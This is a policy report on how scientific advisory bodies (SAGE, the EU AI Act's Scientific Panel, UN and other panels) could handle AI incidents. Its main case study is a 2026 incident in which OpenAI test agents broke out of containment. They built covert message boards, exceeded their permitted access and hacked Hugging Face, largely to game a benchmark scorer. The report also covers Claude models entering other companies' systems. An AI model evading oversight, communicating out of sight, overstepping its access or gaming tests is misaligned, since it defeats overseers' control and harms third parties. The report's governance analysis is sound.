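# Scientific advisory bodies for AI incidents: mandate, independence and access to decision-makers

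## AI incidents and the bodies that advise governments on them

A scientific advisory body is a group of experts that tells decision-makers what the evidence shows and how uncertain it is, and leaves the decision to them. Governments have long relied on such groups in emergencies. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among British livestock, the UK government's chief scientific adviser set up a science group that met from March to November. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has done this work since 2009. According to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, it provides a single source of co-ordinated advice to the cabinet and to COBR, the crisis meetings chaired by the prime minister or a senior minister.

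Artificial intelligence came late to this arrangement. The European Union appointed a panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 to help enforce its AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Six weeks later AI agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another firm. (An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, without a person directing each one.)

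### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or nearly causes it. The definition deliberately includes near misses and events that happen before a product is sold.

Laws tend to define incidents more narrowly. Article 73 of the AI Act covers the reporting of serious incidents in high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise its draft guidelines for assuming a single system, a single event and a single line of cause. Whether the Act covers tests is disputed. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament say current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, while the Commission says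 it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

British MPs have taken a broader view of what counts as an incident. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions that include whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour by models, circumvented safeguards and signs that human control may be failing. All of these can occur without causing damage. The definition matters for advisers because a body whose remit covered only harm from products on the market would have had no clear grounds to examine the OpenAI case.

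### Advisers, regulators, investigators and testers

Four other kinds of body do neighbouring work, and people easily mistake them for advisers.

A regulator holds legal powers over companies. In the EU this is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that develop the models and place them on the market. The AI Office has about 125 staff. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and call for changes, and the AI Act backs these powers with fines. The EU Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and national authorities but has no such powers. It can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The AI Office then decides how to respond.

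Accident investigators work backwards from an event to its cause. After an air crash, for example, the US National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders and publishes its findings, often a year or more later. AI has no established public body of that kind. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has called for something close to it. Under its proposal, companies would log misbehaviour by their agents and open the most serious cases to a deeper inquiry, which outside researchers would ideally run or at least review, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Advisers usually have to give their advice well before such an inquiry could finish.

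Testing institutes measure what a model can do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published tests of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, within six days. An analysis summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter points out that the institute relies on the goodwill of providers for this, and recommends combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers.

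An assessment panel reviews the state of knowledge at set intervals. One example is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and a group of governments supports. Another is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose launch by the United Nations appears in *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*, a bulletin from the German internet industry association eco. During an emergency, a minister can learn from their reports what researchers knew some months earlier about agents escaping from test environments, but not what happened in the past few days.

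Existing bodies mix these roles. Members of the EU panel may carry out model evaluations for the AI Office, which is a tester's job. The European Commission's list of members includes Bengio and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who was one of three people to investigate the OpenAI incident from inside the company. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because few people are qualified. But a regulator may punish a company, while a tester often needs its co-operation, so a company that cannot tell which of them it is talking to has a reason to say less.

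### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people build on. The attack on it is the best-documented AI incident so far. In such a case, a government needs to know whether the incident is still going on, whether it could recur, whether the company should pause the model, and who else is exposed. The incident's dates show how much of this information becomes available, and when.

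In May, while OpenAI was training new research models in closed environments, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw some of this in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff repaired the affected system, which wiped the board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several missed signals. A government could have asked whether this might happen again only if it had known about it.

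By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. The outside investigators later counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. OpenAI did not know an attack was under way, so no government could have learned of it from the company.

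Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had run from end to end. The company had removed the intruder from its servers, found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, and reported the matter to law enforcement. It was still checking whether customer data had leaked and did not know which model was behind the attack. From 13 to 19 July, agents were also pushing deeper into OpenAI's internal network. An advisory group that met on 17 July with only this disclosure could reasonably have told ministers that the intruder was out, while the same agents were still active in OpenAI's network. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face that day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

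An alert inside OpenAI on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests. They linked their agents to the attack on 20 July, and the company announced this on 21 July. Until then, nobody outside the company could ask whether to pause the two models involved. The main one was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and made inaccessible to researchers. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and was already a commercial product. OpenAI (2026) explained that the test had run without the safeguards that apply to public use. That is a good reason to leave the product on sale if the safeguards would have stopped the behaviour, and a government would have wanted somebody other than OpenAI to check whether they would. UK AISI had tested the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, but there was no comparable public evidence for the prototype.

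The list of those exposed grew for weeks, and one drawn up on 21 July would have needed two updates within ten days. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests, and that they had exploited a previously unknown flaw in an outside vendor's software package. Two days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three companies, also during cybersecurity tests.

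Whether the attack on Hugging Face could recur depends on why it happened, and the first accounts differed. The benchmark, ExploitGym, asks a model to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. In July OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions. On 26 August OpenAI published its full report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published theirs. According to METR and Redwood investigators interviewed for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents could already produce the hidden string for any task and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass the answers off as honest ones.

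OpenAI's August summary supports much of this reading, though it still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. It adds that the scorer in use did not contain the check that the agents were trying to defeat. Putting the answers out of reach would help if agents were after the answers, but if they had learned in training to satisfy a scorer by any available means, any hard test with a weak boundary could produce the same result. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), published days later, took the more pessimistic view that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment.

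The EU Scientific Panel existed throughout this period. It held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, then supplied questions for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every instance in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. Largely the same questions had come up in July. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, presented its work on 18 November to the AI Board, where member states meet, at a session that also reviewed recent incidents.

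### Why AI incidents strain advisory bodies

Advisers on an epidemic work with material that many laboratories can obtain, and a university virologist can sequence the virus without asking permission. The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack existed inside one company, which had never meant to release it, so that company's employees understood it best. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That window leaves out the warning signs of May and June and most of the later activity in OpenAI's own network. The Indian Express quotes Commission officials saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before going public, so the regulator also began with what the companies chose to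 report. According to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office later judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

Speed is another difficulty. The worst of the break-in happened over one weekend and the following Monday. Hugging Face used AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Its first attempt failed because the safety filters of commercial models rejected the attack data, so it switched to an openly available model running on its own machines. A committee of professors given the same logs would face the same obstacle with commercial models, and would probably lack the machines to run an open one.

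Even complete records may not establish the cause of an incident. OpenAI names four contributing patterns: cheating on tasks, persistence when a task looks impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over goals from one another. Each suggests a different remedy. Fernández Ashman and colleagues give cases with no single culprit, such as the pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, or the automated trading systems in the "Flash Crash" of 2010. In such cases, the most accurate scientific finding may be a list of causes with rough weights, which is awkward for a minister who has to decide whether to act against one company.

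The effects of an incident also cross borders more easily than legal powers and evidence do. OpenAI is American, while Hugging Face has French founders and users worldwide. In the autumn, the Commission was still asking whether the EU had been affected. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. US export controls also delayed the EU's testing of Mythos for months, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. A government may therefore need advice on a model that its own experts have never been able to run.

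Five existing bodies cover parts of this ground.

| Body | Whom it advises | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | The AI Office and national authorities | Standing since June 2026; regular meetings, and special ones such as that of 9 October |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN member states | Yearly report |
| International AI Safety Report | The governments that support it | Roughly once a year, with shorter updates between editions |
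| UK AI Security Institute | UK ministers and officials | Continuously, as it tests models |
| SAGE | COBR and the UK cabinet | Only in an emergency, with members to suit it |

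## What the body may be asked and who can set it to work

An advisory body starts work when a decision-maker calls it, when its own members decide to act, or on a scheduled date. In an AI incident, the trigger affects how soon the advisers meet and usually what they discuss, since whoever starts the work also tends to write the question.

### When ministers call

Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR can activate SAGE. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to open COBR, in consultation with the Cabinet Office and the department that leads on the risk. Whoever runs COBR should consider from the outset whether SAGE is needed and keep that under review. Ministers and officials therefore make both of the decisions required before SAGE can meet.

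The guidance lists four needs that can trigger SAGE: scientific or technical advice for decisions that cut across departments; co-ordination of that advice at UK level; joint advice for a collective response to an emergency in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland; and advice that fits the particular emergency. It sets no threshold of deaths or damage and does not list specific hazards, so SAGE has been able to work on pandemic flu in 2009, volcanic ash in 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Salisbury poisonings in 2018 and Covid-19. The triggers would not exclude an AI incident, even one that began in an American company's test environment. COBR may also seek advice, under the same triggers, on emergencies abroad that affect British interests.

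The weak point is the stage before COBR opens. On 16 July 2026 ministers could see that a company had already removed its intruder. They knew of no harm in Britain and had no obvious decision to take, and prime ministers do not open COBR in those circumstances. For such cases the guidance has a "precautionary SAGE", which the Government Chief Scientific Adviser may call when an escalating or imminent risk raises scientific questions but has not yet required COBR. This is the most useful provision in the document for AI, because a scientist can start the work before a minister sees the need.

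Whether SAGE meets still depends on what the chief scientific adviser knows. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was a much better reason to meet than the disclosure of 16 July, because the announcement named a model that was already on sale. SAGE reports to COBR, so before COBR opens, the chief scientific adviser would also have to find the right minister and persuade them to listen.

Britain has a faster arrangement for chemical, biological and radiation incidents. When an unknown contaminant threatens the public, the UK Health Security Agency runs a process called Emergency Coordination of Scientific Advice, which gives joint advice before SAGE or its local equivalent has been convened. An unidentified AI agent moving through other people's networks poses a similar problem in its first hours, but the process does not cover it.

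In the British system, each kind of risk has a lead government department, which plans for it and builds a network of scientific contacts in advance. For AI the natural candidate is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses UK AISI. But an AI incident may first appear as another kind of emergency. If a model's failure disrupted hospitals, the health department would expect to lead, and if agents were breaking into company networks, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre would both have a claim. When the lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and co-ordinates the response in the meantime. The guidance treats this as rare and gives the example of an emergency that affects several sectors equally. A fault in a widely used AI model would be such an emergency, so the Cabinet Office would probably be in charge at first,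 without the scientific contacts that a lead department should have prepared. Ministers could avoid this by naming the lead department now.

Deciding when to end the work raises a similar problem. SAGE normally stands down once cross-government decisions are no longer needed, but when the end of an emergency is hard to define, participants are usually kept on alert for a while. That practice would have suited the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed further intrusions within nine days of the 21 July announcement.

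### When the panel raises the alarm

The EU Scientific Panel can, on its own initiative, issue a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model, which the AI Act calls a qualified alert. Holistic AI's *Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces Article 90 of the Act, under which the panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 51 covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties.

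"Reason to suspect" is a modest standard of proof, but the other conditions are stricter, and one is a problem for incidents during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a literal reading, a panel could have issued an alert about GPT-5.6 Sol but not about the prototype that played the main part in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission takes the broader view that an escape affecting the EU market brings the model under the Act, which an official repeats in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A cautious panel could have based its alert on GPT-5.6 Sol and described the prototype's part among the facts.

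The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the panel works, allows members to decide at any time to prepare an alert. For ordinary tasks, the Commission picks the members, usually a rapporteur to lead and two contributors. It pays them only when the AI Office has requested the task, so experts who draft an alert on their own initiative work unpaid, on top of their regular jobs. They can collect evidence while they work. If three members want a hearing with outside parties, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one, and a third of the panel can back a request for documents from the company.

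The alert then needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 of 60. Because the majority is of all members, not of votes cast, an expert who is travelling or has stepped aside over a conflict of interest has the same effect as one who votes against. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. This would make a majority much easier to reach if the panel used it for alerts. The Commission requires a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for a provider.

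Under Article 90, an alert has to include a description of the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the company that provides the model. The panel must therefore know whose model was involved, and no alert about the attack on Hugging Face could have met that requirement before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. At the start of an incident, the panel may know only who was attacked.

The AI Office must provide a secure interface for members to send an alert and later correct, modify or withdraw it, which helps when the facts of an incident keep changing. The Office has two weeks to process an alert, counted from when it receives a complete one. If it asks for more information, the alert remains incomplete until the answer arrives, and the regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask. The panel therefore cannot safely plan for a wait shorter than two weeks, which is already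 long in a fast-moving incident.

The AI Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board and then uses its ordinary powers. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), or request under Article 93 that the provider comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the usual order, in which an evaluation follows if the company's information is insufficient. An alert about a concrete risk can shorten this process, because Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model with systemic risk in response to such an alert.

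If the AI Office launches a measure, the secretariat and the panel's chair appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on it. If the AI Office closes the alert, the regulation does not oblige it to give reasons. That is odd, since it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents or a national authority's request for help. Panel members whose alert has failed could use an explanation, if only to learn whether the AI Office doubted their facts or doubted that it had the power to act.

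A few outside bodies can also give the panel work. The AI Office sets it tasks. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act in the member states, can ask for its help with their own cases, but their requests go through the AI Office, which checks that each is necessary and proportionate. A prime minister or health minister cannot put questions to the panel directly.

Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist who covers EU technology policy, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor models between August 2025 and August 2026, before it had full investigative powers. The panel took office on 1 June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there was nobody to send an alert. No alert had become public by 25 November 2026. A confidential one is possible, but there is none in the Commission's own account of the panel's work after the October meeting.

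### The special meeting of 9 October 2026

The panel's response to the summer's incidents began when a politician, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the special meeting of 9 October, eighty days after OpenAI had admitted its models' part in the attack. According to Punto Informatico, she referred to losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that test models. The Commission says the agenda also covered whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

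By then the AI Office had already used its new powers, which took effect on 2 August. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, including questions to leading developers about their general practice in security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents themselves on Friday 6 November, four weeks after the special meeting. The panel had contributed to these questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the questions to journalists in Lisbon by saying that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI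 Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a subject close to the panel's October agenda.

On 23 November, almost six months after its appointment, the panel met in person for the first time and was still deciding what to study. The AI Office invited members to suggest topics, and they discussed the scope of the panel's initial work in five areas, including loss of control.

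An alert in late July would have given the AI Office little new information, since it already knew about the attack, but it would have set a deadline. If the panel had sent a complete alert about GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 July, the AI Office would have had to decide by 5 August, three days after its powers took effect, and could then have evaluated the model. But the panel's 31 members, who had been in post for seven weeks, would have had to agree within a day on a text about events that OpenAI was still investigating. September was more realistic, because by then OpenAI and two outside groups had published their reports and the AI Office had its powers. Members may have thought an alert pointless once the AI Office was requesting information, but a majority vote for one would have put on record that the panel saw a concrete risk. The special meeting produced no public finding of that kind.

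Others have asked for more than the present procedure offers. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, with members of the European Parliament and researchers, have urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow the information requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Before the leaders' first talks on AI, covered in Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin*, Estonia and Finland wrote that they want EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents. The procedure does have a gap here, because an alert goes to the AI Office, which must inform the AI Board before it acts, but no step brings the matter to heads of government.

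### When the calendar decides

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their mandate is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military field, and to present one summary report a year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. The report should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year. *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (UN Transcripts, 2026) covers a briefing on the panel held on 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

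The United States voted against the UN panel's members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Washington opposes international regulation of AI because it fears it would harm innovation. American opposition does not prevent the panel from reviewing published research. It would matter more during an incident, because the company concerned would probably be American and the panel has no legal power to obtain anything from it.

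The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers only general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Its editors found yearly publication too slow for the field, so they published two short updates in October and November 2025.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the University of Oxford had recommended a similar division of labour in 2024. They proposed that the UN run a broad assessment with deep involvement of its member states, while a separate body led by independent scientists report every year on only the risks of advanced AI. They reasoned that the UN can get almost every government to take part, while a smaller scientific group can go deeper and write more freely. This is a good design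 for assessments, but it makes no provision for emergencies.

Such bodies could still help in an incident. The editors of the Safety Report could publish an update within weeks on what researchers already know about, for example, agents that escape from test environments. This would most help governments without their own expert panel. The UN co-chairs could use one of their briefings for the same purpose. Both groups work mainly from published evidence, so neither could have told a minister on 21 July whether GPT-5.6 Sol was safe to leave on sale.

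Some governments want an international body to monitor AI more continuously. Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create one for AI safety, with 20 other signatories and the EU's backing, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. In an incident, much will depend on who may convene such a body at short notice.

### A yes-or-no question in January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) already has a procedure for cross-border emergencies. Under the International Health Regulations, its director-general convenes an Emergency Committee of experts to advise on whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", and then makes the decision. The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a co-ordinated international response.

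When the committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members disagreed about whether to advise declaring an emergency. Several thought it was too early, and the committee's statement linked this to the "restrictive and binary" nature of the category. The members agreed that the situation was urgent, but the publicly reported outcome was that no emergency had been declared. The committee also suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. A week later, China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and the virus was spreading between people in several other countries. On 30 January the committee advised declaring an emergency, and the director-general did so the same day.

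The form of the question explains only part of what went wrong. An independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting, so answering "no" delayed the declaration by about a week. The panel also found that most governments did little for the whole of February, when the declaration was already in force. The yes-or-no format did clearer damage by hiding information. The committee considered the matter urgent and was seriously divided, but it had to give a one-word answer, and a busy minister would have heard only that word. When member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, they added a "pandemic emergency" category above the existing one, but still no intermediate level below it.

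The qualified alert has the same weakness. Votes of 31 to 29 and 58 to 2 both produce an alert. A vote of 30 to 30 produces none, and the AI Office may never learn that half the panel was worried. SAGE's practice is better because its advice should state how many experts agree (all, most, some or few), where disagreements come from, and how uncertain the findings are and why. The EU panel could include the same information in the reasons for an alert. When a vote fails, members could also send their divided views to the AI Office as ordinary advice, since the rules let them take up other panel tasks on their own initiative.

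### "Should this model be paused?"

A common rule is that advisers supply science and leave policy to others. Under the UK government's guidance, SAGE explains how an emergency may develop, suggests technical solutions with their costs and drawbacks, and assesses the scientific pros and cons of options that others have proposed. A policy cell in COBR then combines this with advice from lawyers and the intelligence agencies. The Treasury is responsible for economic advice. Under this rule, SAGE could assess the scientific pros and cons of pausing an AI model, but ministers should not ask it whether to do so.

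The rule makes sense because the answer depends on how many businesses and hospitals use the model, the law, relations with the United States and how much risk the public will accept, and computer scientists have no special authority on these points. The rule also makes it harder for ministers to use their advisers to avoid responsibility.

But scientific advice is harder to separate from policy judgement than the rule suggests. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has also judged how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An adviser who reports "no evidence" that a model is dangerous has made such a judgement. Advisers can also show a preference through the options they present. In September 2020 SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of Covid-19 measures to consider for immediate introduction, including a short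 lockdown. These were formally options, but it would have been hard to read the list without concluding that SAGE wanted ministers to act.

Few officials know enough about AI models to work out the options themselves, so if the panel refuses to discuss a pause, the minister may end up relying on the company's own advice. The EU rules go further than the British ones here, since the rapporteur appointed after a successful alert advises the Commission on the measures it adopts, which can include withdrawing the model from the market.

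A better approach is to break up the question. "This model" may mean the version on sale, an internal prototype or both, and "paused" may mean the company closes public access, stops certain tests or stops using the model altogether. The table lists the questions a minister could have asked on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement, with the best answers advisers could have given then.

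| Question for the panel | Best available answer on 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. No outsider had checked. |
| Would the safeguards on the public version have stopped the behaviour? | Unknown. UK AISI had tested the model's cyber capabilities and might have been able to check, with OpenAI's help. |
| How likely is a repeat within a month if nothing changes? | A wide range at best. Investigators were still disagreeing about the agents' motives five weeks later. |
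| Which kind of pause would reduce the risk most? | A halt to similar tests, because the attack came out of one. Closing public access would not have affected the prototype. |
| Which important services would stop working during a pause? | Advisers could list the technical dependencies. Economists would have to estimate the cost. |
| What evidence would change these answers, and when will it arrive? | The company's logs. The first outside investigators published their findings on 26 August. |

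The minister, not the panel, has to decide how much risk is acceptable, so none of these questions covers it. That decision should come before the panel starts work if possible. Advisers who know that the government will tolerate, say, a one-in-a-hundred chance of another break-in within a month can report whether closing public access would bring the risk down to that level. Such a report is close to a recommendation, but the minister has set the threshold.

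Under EU law, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office put that phrase to 60 experts as a yes-or-no question, they could well divide as the WHO committee did, with some voting on the evidence and others on the consequences of a yes. The AI Office would learn more by asking the experts how strong the evidence is and where they disagree, and it could then apply the legal test itself.

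## Whether the body needs a basis in statute

An EU regulation requires the AI Office to process a qualified alert within two weeks. A British prime minister has no legal duty to call SAGE, read its papers or explain a decision that goes against them. People who want to strengthen an advisory body therefore often ask for a "statutory footing", which means that a legislature has laid down the body's existence, duties or powers and a minister cannot remove them alone.

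A basis in statute can include at least seven separate provisions. A law can establish the body. It can oblige ministers to consult it, to answer its advice in public, or to act on that advice. It can also give the body power to obtain information, protect its members' terms of office and guarantee it a budget. Most statutory bodies have only some of these, so a promise of a statutory basis means little until the government says which provisions it will include.

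### Seven provisions and six bodies

Besides SAGE, three of the bodies in the table are British. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises the Home Office on illegal drugs, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises health ministers on vaccines, and the Climate Change Committee advises on cutting emissions. The last column covers the roughly one thousand groups of outside experts that advise American federal agencies under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA).

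| Provision in law | Drugs council | JCVI | Climate Change Committee | SAGE | EU Scientific Panel | US federal advisory committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, Act of 1971 | Yes, order of 1981 | Yes, Act of 2008 | No | Yes, AI Act | Some; others lapse after two years unless renewed |
| Duty to consult | Yes, before controlling a drug | No | Yes, before setting a carbon budget | No | No | Only where another law requires it |
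| Duty to respond in public | No | No | Yes | No | No | Only to public reports by presidential committees |
| Duty to act on the advice | No | Yes, in England, with conditions | No | No | No | No |
| Power to obtain information | No | No | No | No | Indirect, through the AI Office | No |
| Protected terms of office | No | No | Yes, removal only on listed grounds | No | Partly, for two years | Rarely |
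| Budget | Expenses that ministers approve | No | Ministers may fund it | No | Pay for tasks the AI Office requests | No fixed sum |

JCVI has the strongest right in the table. Under 2009 regulations, the health secretary must arrange, as far as is reasonably practicable, for its recommendations on national vaccination programmes in England to take effect. The duty applies only if the committee has assessed cost-effectiveness and the health secretary asked for the recommendation, so a health secretary can avoid being bound by not asking.

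The arrangement works because the question is narrow and the government decides beforehand roughly how much it will pay for a year of healthy life. AI has no comparable threshold, so a law that obliged ministers to withdraw a model whenever a panel recommended it would let the panel decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision ministers should make. If researchers and governments agree on a test for, say, whether a model can escape from a secure environment, a duty to act on the result would be easier to defend.

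The Climate Change Committee has a weaker right that may suit AI better. The government must take the committee's advice into account before it sets a carbon budget, a legal cap on emissions over five years. If it chooses a different level from the one the committee advised, it must publish its reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must reply by an autumn deadline. Labour, coalition and Conservative governments set the first six carbon budgets in line with the committee's advice, though some of that record reflects cross-party agreement on climate policy at the time rather than the force of the duty. The Conservatives have since promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, but they would need to win an election and pass a bill to do it.

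On paper, members of the EU panel are better protected from dismissal than most. Under the European Commission's rules they serve for two years, and the Commission may dismiss those who no longer meet conditions such as independence from AI companies. But all 60 started on 1 June 2026, so their terms will end together in 2028, when the Commission could lawfully appoint an entirely new panel. Staggered terms would prevent this. The panel also depends on the AI Office for its working arrangements. Its secretariat, which the AI Office helps to staff, must agree to its rules of procedure, and the Commission reimburses travel only as far as its budget allows.

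No body in the table can directly compel a company to hand over information, and this gap matters more for AI than for drugs or vaccines.

### Laughing gas and the duty to consult

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires the home secretary to consult the drugs council or receive its recommendation before bringing a substance under control. In September 2021 the home secretary, Priti Patel, asked the council to reassess nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which young people were inhaling from small canisters. The council reported in March 2023 and advised against control under the 1971 Act. It thought the penalties would be out of proportion to the harm and could create difficulties for lawful users, such as hospitals and caterers. It preferred measures to target illegitimate sellers and inform the public.

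The government announced a ban later the same month. Ministers argued that they had to consider antisocial behaviour as well as the harm to users. Parliament approved the order by a large majority, and since 8 November 2023 people who possess the gas in order to get high have faced up to two years in prison.

The ban was legal, since the Act requires ministers to consult the council but not to follow its advice. The duty to consult still had an effect, because ministers could not have banned the gas without asking the council, and MPs had its published report when they voted. The public could also see that the scientists had weighed harms and penalties, while the government was relying on a judgement about behaviour in parks and streets. That judgement is a matter for politicians. An advisory system should produce this kind of open disagreement. The Act did not require ministers to give the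 council their reasons. They did so under a working protocol they had agreed after the dismissal of its chairman, David Nutt, in 2009.

An eighteen-month wait for advice would be a serious problem in an AI incident. If a minister had to consult before restricting a model, and the law set no time limit, the duty would either delay an urgent decision or reduce the consultation to a formality. The drugs law partly addresses this problem. Since 2011 ministers have been able to place a new drug under temporary control for up to a year, after a quicker consultation with the council. A law on AI incidents could let ministers restrict a model at once, require them to seek the panel's advice within days, and end the restriction after a fixed period unless they renewed it after receiving that advice.

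Another weakness of the consultation duties in the table is that they apply only when a government wants to act, such as by controlling a drug or setting a cap. The nitrous oxide case does not show this because ministers were eager to act. In July 2026 the likelier mistake was to do nothing about a commercial model that had taken part in an attack. Doing nothing would not have triggered a duty to consult scientists before restricting the model, and the duty might even have made inaction more attractive. The Climate Change Committee avoids this problem because its reports fall due each year whether or not ministers want them. For AI incidents, the law could instead require the minister to ask for advice within a set number of days of an event, such as a company reporting that a model has escaped its test environment.

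### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The health department founded it in 1964, and Congress later wrote it into other laws. Most private insurers, for example, must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to patients, and the committee draws up the list of vaccines that a federal programme buys for poorer children. The committee therefore had considerable legal weight when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025.

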